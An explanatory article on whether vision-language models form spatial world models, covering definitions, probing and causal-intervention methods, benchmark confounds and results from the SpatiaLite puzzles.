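# Do vision-language models work as spatial world models?

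## What it would mean for a vision-language model to hold a spatial world model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and, in some projects, direct robots. A spatial world model is an internal representation of a scene that a system can read, change and use to predict the results of actions. Humans have something like this, since they can often work out whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase before lifting it.

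Researchers disagree about whether VLMs have anything similar, partly because they use the term "world model" differently. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the term as still ambiguous, since people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict a robot's next action. It helps to look first at how a VLM arrives at an answer, and then at what in that process could count as a world model.

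### From image to answer

Most VLMs combine an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder is usually a transformer, a network whose layers let each patch's vector absorb information from the others. By the last layer, the vector for a patch of mug handle also carries some information about the mug. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains this design for newcomers.

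According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches in a 64 by 64 grid. It then averages neighbouring patches to produce a 16 by 16 grid, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. A token is a language model's unit of input, which in text is a word or part of one. Each visual token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a thin handle may take up a fraction of one token.

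The projector converts these vectors into the language model's format. In Qwen3-VL, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the projector is a small two-layer network that also compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single token (Qwen, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). The language model then handles image and text tokens in much the same way. In its summary of an earlier Qwen model, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors as part of the model's context, like any other token.

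Inside the language model, every token has one vector per layer, and each layer adds a correction to it:

h(i, l+1) = h(i, l) + correction(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l. The correction comes from attention, which brings in information from the hidden states of the same and earlier tokens, and from a feed-forward network, which transforms each hidden state separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state into predictions for the next token (*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, 2026). The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. If the prompt is a photograph and the question "Which way does the handle point?", the model predicts the answer "right" from the hidden state at the last position, which contains information from the visual tokens.

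VLM designs differ in how they pass image information to the language model. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) uses one large matrix instead of a separate encoder. The matrix projects raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model, together with a code for each patch's two-dimensional coordinates. In both designs, the engineers supply each patch's position in the flat image but not its depth, and they include no component specifically for a map of the room. If a VLM has a spatial world model, training must have produced it, in the hidden states and in the weights that update them.

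### The definition

Psychologists proposed world models well before anyone could build one. In 1943, Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works with small-scale models of reality because they make it easier to try out alternatives, just as shipbuilders tested the design of the *Queen Mary* with a model in a tank. In 1948, Edward Tolman argued that rats in a maze form a "cognitive map" of its layout rather than just learning a sequence of turns.

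In the more exact modern definition, a world model is an estimate of P(s' | s, a), the true probability that the world will move to state s' after action a in state s. If a hand slides a dry mug ten centimetres to the right, nearly all the probability falls on one s', but if the table is wet, it spreads over several.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use a weaker definition that requires only a suitable representation of the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. That is a reasonable place to start, but the two definitions differ widely, because a network could represent s perfectly and still be unable to predict how any action would change it.

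A VLM faces a further difficulty because it receives an image rather than the state, and many different scenes could have produced the same image. It has to estimate s before it can use a rule for getting from s to s'. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* that a VLM's forecasts also come out as language. A video generator produces the next frame, which an observer can compare with the real one, whereas a VLM's sentence may fit many different internal estimates or none.

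### Three capacities and a mug

A mug sits on a table, some way to the left of an open cardboard box, with its handle pointing right. The body of the mug is 8 cm across and the handle sticks out another 3 cm, so the mug measures 11 cm from side to side and 8 cm from front to back. The inside of the box measures 9 cm from side to side and 13 cm from front to back. The task is to put the mug upright in the box.

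Three capacities bear on this job, following the division that *Imagine-in-Space* (Lian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses for its SpatiaLite benchmark. The first is *structured representation*, which means encoding each object's position in three dimensions, its orientation and its shape. It supplies s in the formula.

A few labels fall short of this because they don't provide a way to work out answers to questions their author did not foresee. "Mug left of box" is true of the scene, but it would be equally true if the handle pointed at the viewer, if the mug lay on its side, or if the box were a matchbox. It is false from the far side of the table, though nothing has moved. Further labels, such as "handle points right" and "box is narrow", would each settle a question or two. Enough of them, with measurements, would form a structured representation, even though it was written in words. (Whether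 people's own mental images resemble pictures or sentences is an old dispute, and the definition does not depend on the answer.) With measurements, one can work out that the mug will not fit as it stands, because it is 11 cm wide and the space is 9 cm, which can't be worked out from "mug left of box".

*Transformation prediction* is the ability to predict the scene after a stated movement, rotation or change of viewpoint. It gives s' from s and a. In the mug example, the origin is the centre of the mug, with x running to the right and y running away from the viewer. A quarter turn anticlockwise, seen from above, sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The tip of the handle moves from (7, 0) to (0, 7), so it now points away from the viewer. The mug now measures 8 cm from left to right and 11 cm from front to back, and will fit. Seen from table height, the body of the mug now hides the handle.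 A system that tracked only what is visible would lose the handle and could not explain why the turn had helped.

*Strategic planning* means choosing a sequence of actions by simulating their results. Turning the mug and then lifting, carrying and lowering it works, but leaving the turn until last doesn't, because the handle catches on the rim first. To find this out without touching the mug, a planner has to run the prediction several times, feeding each s' back in as the next s, and compare where the sequences end. This requires a goal and a search method, which P(s' | s, a) doesn't include. Gao and colleagues therefore divide a world model into perception and prediction only, and treat planning as something an agent does with the model.

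Small errors also add up over a sequence. If a system predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a four-step sequence entirely right about 81% of the time and a twenty-step sequence about 36% of the time. A VLM may therefore fail at packing boxes even if it predicts a single turn fairly well. It may also succeed without simulating anything, if its training text contained enough advice on packing mugs. A score on the finished task doesn't show how well the model simulates each step, so whether a VLM counts as having a spatial world model depends heavily on what one accepts as evidence.

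### The behavioural standard

By the most permissive standard, a system has a world model if it predicts and acts well enough. A natural objection is that it might succeed through tricks. The best reply so far is the proof in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) that tricks alone cannot produce competence beyond a certain breadth.

Their setting is a world with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent, in which the rule P(s' | s, a) stays fixed and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to n sub-goals to achieve in order. It need not be perfect. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the chance that the best possible agent would have. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can compute an estimate of P(s' | s, a) from its choices alone, with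 an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the transition in question.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a wet mug might sometimes slip when the agent turns it. In a simplified case, the agent can satisfy its goal either by getting at most three slips in ten turns or by getting more than three. An agent that often chose the less likely alternative would fall below the required success rate, so its choice shows which alternative is more likely. Varying the threshold and noting where the agent's choice changes then reveals the probability of a slip.

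If a transition has probability one half, the bound guarantees that this probability can be recovered to within 0.1 from a flawless agent with goals of depth 51. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate allows the same precision if its goals have depth 501, so longer goals can make up for a lower success rate. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

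It is less clear how much of this applies to VLMs, because the proof covers worlds that the agent observes in full, and a photograph shows only part of a scene. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result toward partially observed worlds, and also to less general agents. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model of the transitions. A benchmark with one graded answer per question is closer to this case than to goals of depth 51. They also state that the first proof shows the model is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

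Good performance on a narrower task can be misleading evidence of a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route 97% of the time for origin-destination pairs absent from the training data, even though it had not learned an accurate street map.

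Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models allowed exactly the same onward directions after two different routes to the same corner, given the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10, and a model trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. The map that the researchers drew from the random-walk model's directions had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. When they added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map stayed much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

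The faulty map made the shortest-route model less reliable when it had to take detours. When the researchers replaced about 1% of its turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. When they replaced 10%, the share fell to under a tenth.

The two results are compatible because "Reach this corner" is a single goal, which Richens and colleagues count as depth one, and at that depth their bound is too loose to be informative. The taxi routes show that a high score on the trained task is not enough to infer an accurate world model. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example in a simplified Connect-4 with very tall columns, where a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions. The taxi routes don't discredit behavioural evidence in general, since every test that exposed the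 bad map was also a test of behaviour.

### Looking inside

Li and colleagues argue that behaviour is the wrong evidence for whether a system has a world model. A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses without error by using a stored table of move sequences, but it seems unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game. They add that heated arguments about world models are about how a system works, and often about whether its success will carry over to cases unlike those in the test, which test accuracy can't settle.

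They instead propose a representational standard, under which the hidden states should mirror the scene. Formally, a simple function must map the hidden states to a correct, simplified description of the world. The function is often a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property, such as left or right, from hidden states. For the mug, a researcher would collect hidden states from thousands of pictures and train a probe to read which way the handle points. The function must be simple because a powerful enough probe could compute the direction itself from whatever image information remained in the hidden states, so its success wouldn't show that the model had represented the direction.

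Two further conditions rule out trivial successes. First, the same kind of probe must fail on the raw input, since a network that only preserves a property of its input has not learned it. Second, the property must not simply be what the network outputs. The first condition matters for VLMs because engineers already supply each patch's position in the flat image. Decoding "left in the picture" from hidden states is therefore weak evidence of a spatial model. Depth, or the direction of a partly hidden handle, would be better evidence.

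Even a good probe result can mislead. A linear probe correctly read the current intersection from the hidden states of the shortest-route taxi model in 91% of cases, yet the same model scored 0.10 on continuing from a shared corner. The probe can't show why. The model may have had its location right but the connections between streets wrong, or it may have encoded its location but made little use of it when choosing its next turn.

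The causal standard addresses the second possibility by requiring that the answers depend on these states. The best argument for it is that a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so some linear function will probably pick out some feature of the scene, whether or not any later layer uses it. A causal edit tests this dependence by changing the hidden state and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 study of a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

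In the mug example, a researcher would leave the photograph unchanged and edit the part of the hidden states that encodes the handle's direction, so that it represents "away from the viewer". The model should then change its answer from no to yes when asked whether the mug will fit in the box as it stands, but still give the same answer about the mug's colour. If the first answer doesn't change, it is harder to draw a firm conclusion, because a transformer may store the same information at several layers and an edit at one layer may miss the copy the model uses to answer. Even if both answers are as expected, the result may not hold for other inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that a general-purpose system will at most have local world models, which work for some kinds of input and not others, and that many networks combine a partial model with rules of thumb.

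So far, this concerns only s. An edit that flips the answer to "Which way does the handle point?" supports only structured representation. To support transformation prediction, the researcher would have to edit the starting direction, ask for the direction after a quarter turn, and find that the answer had moved by the same angle as the edit. To support planning, the edit would also have to change the sequence of actions the model chooses. For example, if the edit makes the handle already point away from the viewer, the model should leave out the turn.

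## How tests can separate representation, prediction and planning

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly. If a question requires a VLM to read a scene, predict a change and choose actions, the score depends on all three abilities, so two models with the same score may fail for quite different reasons.

Suppose that the mug task ends in one graded plan, and that success at each stage is independent of success at the others. Model A reads the scene correctly 80% of the time, predicts correctly from a right reading 70% of the time, and plans correctly from right predictions 90% of the time. Model B's figures are 60%, 95% and 88%. If a mistake at any stage ruins the plan, their scores are almost equal:

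A: 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 50.4%

B: 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.88 = 50.2%

Now a tester gives both models the correct layout, so they don't have to extract it from the photograph. The first factor becomes 1, and A rises to 63% and B to 83.6%. B mostly needed a more accurate reading of the scene. A loses more in prediction, and improving its image encoder could not raise it above 63%.

The last step depends on the independence assumption. A's 70% comes only from scenes it read correctly, which are probably the easier ones. If A predicted correctly only half the time on the scenes it had misread, supplying the layout would raise its score to 59.4% instead of 63%.

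### Supplying the layout

Some tests give the model the true spatial layout, usually as coordinates in text or a map seen from above. A large gain in score shows that the model can use the layout once it has it, and that much of its original error came from failing to extract the layout from the image. In *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), adding written 3D data raised proprietary models' scores by 30.7 points.

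However, a written layout also changes the task. If the layout puts the tip of a mug's handle at (7, 0), a quarter turn only requires swapping two numbers and perhaps changing a sign. A model could do this algebra and still be unable to work out the same rotation for a mug it has only seen. A small gain from the written layout is also ambiguous, because the model may be bad at prediction or just bad at using coordinates.

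A variation on this method gives the model its own reading of the scene. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, whose objects are made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and mostly shown from two opposite sides. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-27B counted the blocks of every colour correctly for 68.6% of objects. It named the most common colours correctly 35.0% of the time from the images alone, and 74.2% of the time when the researchers added its own counts to the question. For objects where those counts were all correct, adding them raised accuracy from 40.8% to 99.4%.

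The model could count the blocks and could compare written counts, but it often failed to combine these skills when it answered from the images. This fault therefore doesn't clearly belong to either stage of the simple calculation above.

### Scoring prediction on scenes the model has read correctly

Testers can also leave the prompt unchanged, ask separate questions about what is in each scene, and score predictions only where the model answered those questions correctly. Gao and colleagues used this method in WM-ABench (2025), an early attempt to test perception separately from prediction. The benchmark covers 23 dimensions with more than 100,000 questions from six simulators. Its perception questions concern space, time, motion, quantity and visual properties such as colour. Its prediction questions concern single events or actions, sequences of them, and several happening at once.

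Gao and colleagues made the wrong options plausible by simulating either a different action from the same starting state or the same action from a different starting state. For the mug, one wrong picture might show the result of a clockwise turn, and another might show the result of the correct turn if the handle had started towards the viewer. A model can't eliminate these pictures just by checking for ones that look odd.

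In the main experiments, Qwen2-VL had the highest average on both halves, with 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. These averages alone can't show that prediction is the weaker ability, because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty. Gao and colleagues also reported more useful scores for collisions, slides and drops, keeping only the cases in which all the models had answered every relevant perception question correctly. With this filter, the accuracy of the four models they compared changed by between −1.09 and +4.02 points.

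If misread scenes had caused most of the errors, removing them should have helped much more. The filter probably also favoured easy scenes, which makes the small gains stronger evidence that something else was wrong. Still, a model can guess a perception question correctly, and the questions may not have covered everything the prediction depended on, such as an object's exact speed. The result is good evidence of a separate fault in prediction, but it doesn't measure that fault precisely.

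The scores are dated. Within the same project, newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81–85% on predicting the results of driving actions, compared with 60% for GPT-4o.

### Comparing closely related questions

Paired endpoints test whether a model can predict something that it can recognise. For the mug, the tester asks which way the handle points in the original photograph and in a photograph of the turned mug. In a separate trial, the model sees only the original and has to predict which way the handle will point after the turn. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for images turned upside down.

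A model that passes both reading tests but fails the prediction can evidently recognise the starting and final states. It may be unable to work out the second from the first, but it may also have misinterpreted the instruction, or worked out the new state internally and failed to express it. Success is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned a verbal rule that "right" becomes "away" after a quarter turn. Such a rule is less useful when the test uses unfamiliar angles and axes.

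Another approach changes either the geometry or the appearance of the starting scene. Painting the mug red should not affect whether it fits in the box, but starting with the handle pointing away should, because the same quarter turn now makes the mug too wide. A model that has learned only the usual result of turning a mug could pass the first test and fail the second. *WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes both kinds of change while keeping the action and the question fixed.

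WM-ABench contains a clear failure of the first kind. When Gao and colleagues varied one property at a time, they found that models tended to judge blue objects to be moving faster than green ones. To measure such effects, they calculated how far accuracy moved from its average as they changed a property:

(1/N) Σ |p̄ − pᵢ| / p̄

Here pᵢ is the accuracy under variation i, p̄ is the average accuracy, and N is the number of variations. For counting tasks, changing the colour gave a value of 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 17% for Qwen2.5-VL. Because everything else stayed fixed, the colour must have caused the difference. A model that associates colour with speed will also tend to make bad predictions about moving objects, even if it has learned how speed affects a collision. Passing a colour test is weaker evidence than failing one, since it rules out only the link that the tester chose to vary.

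### Linear probes and their controls

Linear probes can detect scene information that a model's answers don't express, but a probe may succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a second task that it could learn only by memorising. In the mug example, each mug design would get a random direction label that stayed the same whichever way the handle pointed.

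Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses this definition in its survey of interpretability methods. If a probe scores 90% on real handle directions and 85% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 90% is little evidence about what the model encodes. If it scores 30% on the random ones instead, the hidden states are much more likely to encode the direction in an accessible form. Another check is to put all pictures of a given object in the same set, either training or test.

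A probe can fail even when the information is present. In the BedBench experiments, probes trained on averaged image features from the 100 benchmark objects recovered the full colour counts for at most 3.5% of objects. A probe that could weight some patches more than others, trained on 800 objects, recovered them for 65.0%. It was trained on the tokens that enter the language model of Qwen3.5-27B, yet before fine-tuning the VLM gave the right counts for only 3.0%. The second probe was more flexible than a linear one and so did more of the computation itself, but the difference shows how much a negative result can depend on the probe.

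The taxi probe did not show whether the model used what it had encoded. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that networks can encode a property even when their task doesn't require it. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another. A linear probe read the right answer from the hidden states 94% of the time, compared with 63% with shuffled labels. The model itself answered correctly 59% of the time with the photograph and 60% with a blank grey image.

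Liao and colleagues attribute the 94% to a habit of answering "above". This can't be the whole explanation, because a constant habit would give the probe the same signal whichever answer was right. The probe must have used something that varied between questions, perhaps the photograph or the names of the objects, since lamps tend to be above rugs. Either way, the result with the blank image shows that the photograph did not improve the model's accuracy on these questions.

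### Causal edits

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs use what they encode about position. The researchers ran models on a photograph and its mirror image with the same question. At a chosen layer, they replaced some hidden states from the first run with the corresponding ones from the second, then continued the run. Swapping the hidden states of the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, and swapping those of the text tokens had more effect in later ones. Swapping only those of the tokens that named the objects worked in a narrow band of middle layers. As a control, the researchers changed the image's colours instead of mirroring it, which produced mostly noise.

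They also extracted a vector for each position in a four-by-four grid, averaging over many objects so that the vector represented position and little else. Adding vectors chosen to reverse the model's answer reversed it in about 64% of cases, the median across 11 VLMs. Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5% of cases, so a substantial part of the 64% may have come from simply disturbing the model. The evidence that position influences the answer is the difference between these two rates.

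Even a well-controlled edit may create a hidden state that the model would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example in which a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the circle.

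This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But the unnatural state may also activate a pathway that is normally inactive and happens to produce the answer the researcher expected. The edit then shows that the model can reach this answer, but it may not be using its usual route. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that edits can work through dormant pathways, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice.

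The blank-image control can also test whether amplifying a signal inside a model recovers unused visual knowledge. When Liao and colleagues amplified the above/below signal in their model, accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. The same edit raised accuracy by 19 points with a grey image, so it was strengthening something that didn't depend on the photograph.

### When a model can operate on its representation

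For transformation prediction, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialProbe*, give a condition that compares a scene before and after a change:

T(E(x), g) ≈ E(x_g)

Here x is a picture of the scene and E(x) is the model's representation of it. g is a change to the scene, such as a quarter turn, and x_g is a picture taken after that change. T is whatever the model does to its representation when given a description of g. The condition, known as equivariance, requires that updating the representation of the old scene give roughly the representation the model would form from a picture of the new one.

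In the mug example, x shows the handle pointing right and the text describes a quarter turn anticlockwise. The updated hidden states should then encode "away from the viewer", as they would if the model had received a photograph of the turned mug. If they still encode "right", the model has represented the mug's original orientation but has not updated it for the turn. The condition is useful only if E already distinguishes the scenes, because a model that gave every photograph the same hidden state would also satisfy it.

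Yang, Yin and colleagues check the condition for one property at a time, because the two sets of hidden states will differ in other ways. A probe trained on descriptions of turning mugs might learn to infer the result from the words, so they train it on questions in which some other object moves. They score only scenes where a probe reads the property correctly from both the original picture and the picture taken afterwards. They then subtract the rate at which the probe indicates an update when the description is about a bystander object. The difference estimates how often the model updated the right object in the right way.

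These are forward questions, in which the model is told the action and must predict its result. In inverse questions, the model is given the pictures from before and after and must identify the action. These need a different correction. If the second picture shows the mug in mid-air, a model could infer that someone lifted it without comparing the two pictures. Yang, Yin and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy of a probe that is given only the more revealing picture.

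For planning, the condition must also hold over repeated operations. For example, four quarter turns should bring the model back close to E(x).

### Ways to score well without a spatial model

Guessing is the simplest confound. A model that works out half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest scores 62.5% on average. Chance can also be too low a baseline if some answers are more common than others. When BedBench removed the images, three models answered 3 to every question about the number of visible floors and were right 43% of the time. In a separate control where the correct option was always third, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images.

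Language offers better shortcuts. In an example from *SpatialChain* (2026), a model that has learned that cups are usually on tables and people on chairs can answer many questions about where things are without using the visual input. Some shortcuts come from the way a benchmark's questions are generated. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes finding them by training a language model on the text of some test questions and testing it on the others. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor spaces, this training raised a model's score without the videos by 17.9 points. Removing questions that were especially vulnerable to such shortcuts lowered a fine-tuned model's score without the videos from 44.7 to 32.0.

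Some prompts describe the layout in words. "The handle points right. Where will it point after a quarter turn?" tests a kind of spatial reasoning, but a model can answer it without the accompanying photograph. Running the whole test without images detects this problem and the previous two. *Lost on Campus* (2026), for example, reports that without images, Qwen3.5-27B does about as well on the paper's diagnostic questions as it would by choosing at random or always giving the most common answer, and that it does substantially better with images.

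A model may also use the image but judge depth by an object's height in the picture. Objects further away on the ground appear higher in a photograph, so "higher" is often a good substitute for "further". *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that the two agreed in 80.9% of the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench and conflicted in only 10.7%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two million spatial examples raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9% on the questions where they agreed, but lowered it from 32.6% to 24.0% on those where they conflicted. Since the first group is much larger, the overall score would hide the decline.

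Testing a model with a blank image can't reveal whether it judges distance by an object's height in the image, because that shortcut relies on visual input. Min and colleagues instead built SpatialTunnel, a set of artificial corridors with objects on the floor, walls and ceiling. Moving an object from the floor to a wall or the ceiling at a fixed depth changes its height in the image but not its distance. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.776 when height and distance agreed and 0.360 when they conflicted. A score of 0.5 would mean it favored neither answer.

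Planning tasks have a further confound because a system may find a correct plan by search, without any image of the scene. If the prompt lists the starting state, the goal and the effect of each action, a short program can try sequences until one works. With four possible actions, there are only 256 sequences of length four. A VLM that can run code could write this program, and one that can act in a simulator could keep trying until it succeeded. Either would solve the planning problem, but the program or the simulator would have done the simulation. To test whether the VLM itself simulates actions, a tester has to withhold these aids, limit the number of attempts, and ask for the predicted scene after each step as well as the final plan.

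## Five spatial puzzles in the SpatiaLite benchmark

SpatiaLite is a set of five computer-generated puzzles that Lian and colleagues published in November 2025 to test whether VLMs can serve as spatial world models. Alongside the three capacities, they proposed the hypothesis that a spatial world model works mainly by imagination, meaning that it simulates spatial states internally. The simulation could use words and symbols or something closer to pictures, and they concluded that the VLMs of 2025 mostly used words.

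The scores are consistent with this conclusion, but a simpler explanation for many of them is that the models did well on the puzzles whose layout they received as text.

### The puzzles and how the answers are checked

In the mental rotation task, the model sees eight slanted views of an irregular structure of coloured cubes and has to work out how it looks from straight on. Some cubes hide others, so the model has to combine the views. In cube rolling, the model receives the colours of a cube's faces and a list of rolls, and names the colour that ends up on a given face. In the Rubik's cube task, it has to give the state of an initially solved cube after a list of turns.

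The other two puzzles require planning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a 6-by-6 or 7-by-7 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Huarong Dao is a sliding-block puzzle. Blocks can move only into neighbouring empty spaces, so the player often has to move several blocks to make room for another.

Because a program generates every puzzle, the researchers can control the difficulty. Mental rotation gets harder with more cubes (from 4 to 13), cube rolling with a more winding path, the Rubik's cube with more turns, and Huarong Dao with a longer shortest solution. For Sokoban, Lian and colleagues set the difficulty by combining the numbers of dead corners, narrow passages and obstacles, since a level with a short solution can still contain many traps.

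The models answer in free text, and a separate language model extracts the answer. For the first three tasks, the researchers compare this answer with the known solution. For the two planning puzzles, they run the extracted moves in a simulator and accept any plan that works. A guessed plan is unlikely to work, but the simulator checks only the finished plan, not whether the model correctly predicted the board after each move.

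### Rolling a cube in words

Suppose a cube on a board has red on top, orange underneath, blue on its north side, green on the south, white on the east and yellow on the west. It rolls east, north, east and then south, and the model has to name the colour that ends up on top.

A roll to the east moves the top face to the east side, the east face to the bottom, the bottom face to the west side and the west face to the top. The north and south faces stay where they are. The other directions follow the same pattern, which gives:

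| Roll | Top | Bottom | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | orange | blue | green | white | yellow |
| East | yellow | white | blue | green | red | orange |
| North | green | blue | yellow | white | red | orange |
| East | orange | red | yellow | white | green | blue |
| South | yellow | white | red | orange | green | blue |

The answer is yellow. Each row comes from the one above it by moving four words and leaving two in place, which doesn't require picturing a cube. A model that writes out the rows can also refer to the last one instead of tracking the cube internally. A longer path only adds more rows of the same difficulty.

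This is still transformation prediction, but it requires very little structured representation if the prompt already lists the colours. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a rolling die was transcribed into text as a list of the three visible faces after each move. A model used this list to work out which colours were on opposite faces and then tracked the die almost perfectly.

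Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Real-Bench*, use a version that is harder to put into words. Each face of their cube carries a three-by-three grid of symbols, and the model has to read both the faces and the path from images. Six colour words are no longer enough, because a grid can end up on the right face but turned the wrong way. Their answer checker tracks the cube's orientation with a matrix:

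R(k) = Q(d) R(k−1)

Here R(k) is the orientation after k rolls, and Q(d) is the effect of a roll in direction d. With x pointing east, y north and z up, a roll to the east sends (x, y, z) to (z, y, −x). The centre of the top face therefore moves to the east side, from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0), as in the table. A model could do this algebra in text too, but it would first have to read 54 symbols correctly.

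### What the models of 2025 scored

The strongest VLMs tested were reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Lian and colleagues also included DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that accepts only text. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | Humans | o4-mini | o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation | 100.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 20.5 | 4.7 | – | – |
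| Cube rolling | 85.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 51.3 | 75.6 | 16.7 |
| Rubik's cube | 92.3 | 74.5 | 77.6 | 67.3 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 16.7 |
| Sokoban | 99.2 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 30.6 | 3.6 | 77.3 | – |
| Huarong Dao | 98.6 | 58.4 | 66.8 | 52.3 | 4.9 | 71.5 | – |

OpenAI's o4-mini beat the human volunteers at cube rolling and still scored 94.5% on the hardest setting. On mental rotation, where people made no mistakes, the best model score was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 20.5%. It scored 43% on structures of at most five cubes, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the number of cubes grew. DeepSeek-R1, which takes only text as input, had the highest score of any model on Huarong Dao.

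Ten graduate-level volunteers provided the human scores by answering 30 questions per puzzle, with scratch paper and a two-minute limit, while the models had a cap on output length. The volunteers could have written the same table of colours on the scratch paper, so their errors in cube rolling, where they scored 85.3%, may mostly reflect slips and lack of time. The Rubik's cube score seems to count single squares, because its chance level is one in six and a guesser would almost never get the whole cube right.

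On the hardest settings, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 10,000 tokens per puzzle on average. Lian and colleagues say this is more than these models use on complex mathematics problems. On hard planning puzzles, the two models often got stuck making unproductive moves and kept writing.

### The same puzzle as text and as a picture

For Huarong Dao and the Rubik's cube, Lian and colleagues compared three prompts: a symbolic description, an image with a very short instruction, and both. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens the model used.

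| | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huarong Dao, o4-mini | 61.2% (7,100) | 4.5% (7,600) | 58.4% (6,700) |
| Huarong Dao, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% (12,300) | 50.6% (9,500) | 52.3% (11,900) |
| Rubik's cube, o4-mini | 74.3% (6,900) | 66.3% (6,800) | 74.5% (6,600) |
| Rubik's cube, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5% (9,100) | 63.2% (8,700) | 67.3% (8,900) |

The text version of Huarong Dao gives the model the correct board layout. With it, o4-mini solved most of the puzzles, so it could plan once it had the layout, and its 4.5% score from the image is best explained by a failure to read the board. It used about as many tokens with the image as with the text, so it seems to have reasoned at length about a board it had misread. The Rubik's cube puzzles depend much less on the image, because each one starts from a solved cube and the image only has to show which colour is on which face.

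Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well from the picture as from the text, and it used 23% fewer tokens with the picture. To see why, Lian and colleagues examined 200 puzzles that it had solved in both versions. It used fewer tokens with the picture on at least three quarters of the easy ones, but the difference shrank and became less regular as the puzzles got harder. The researchers observed that with the picture, the model quickly identified the main goal and tried out moves, whereas with the text it first divided the problem into sub-goals.

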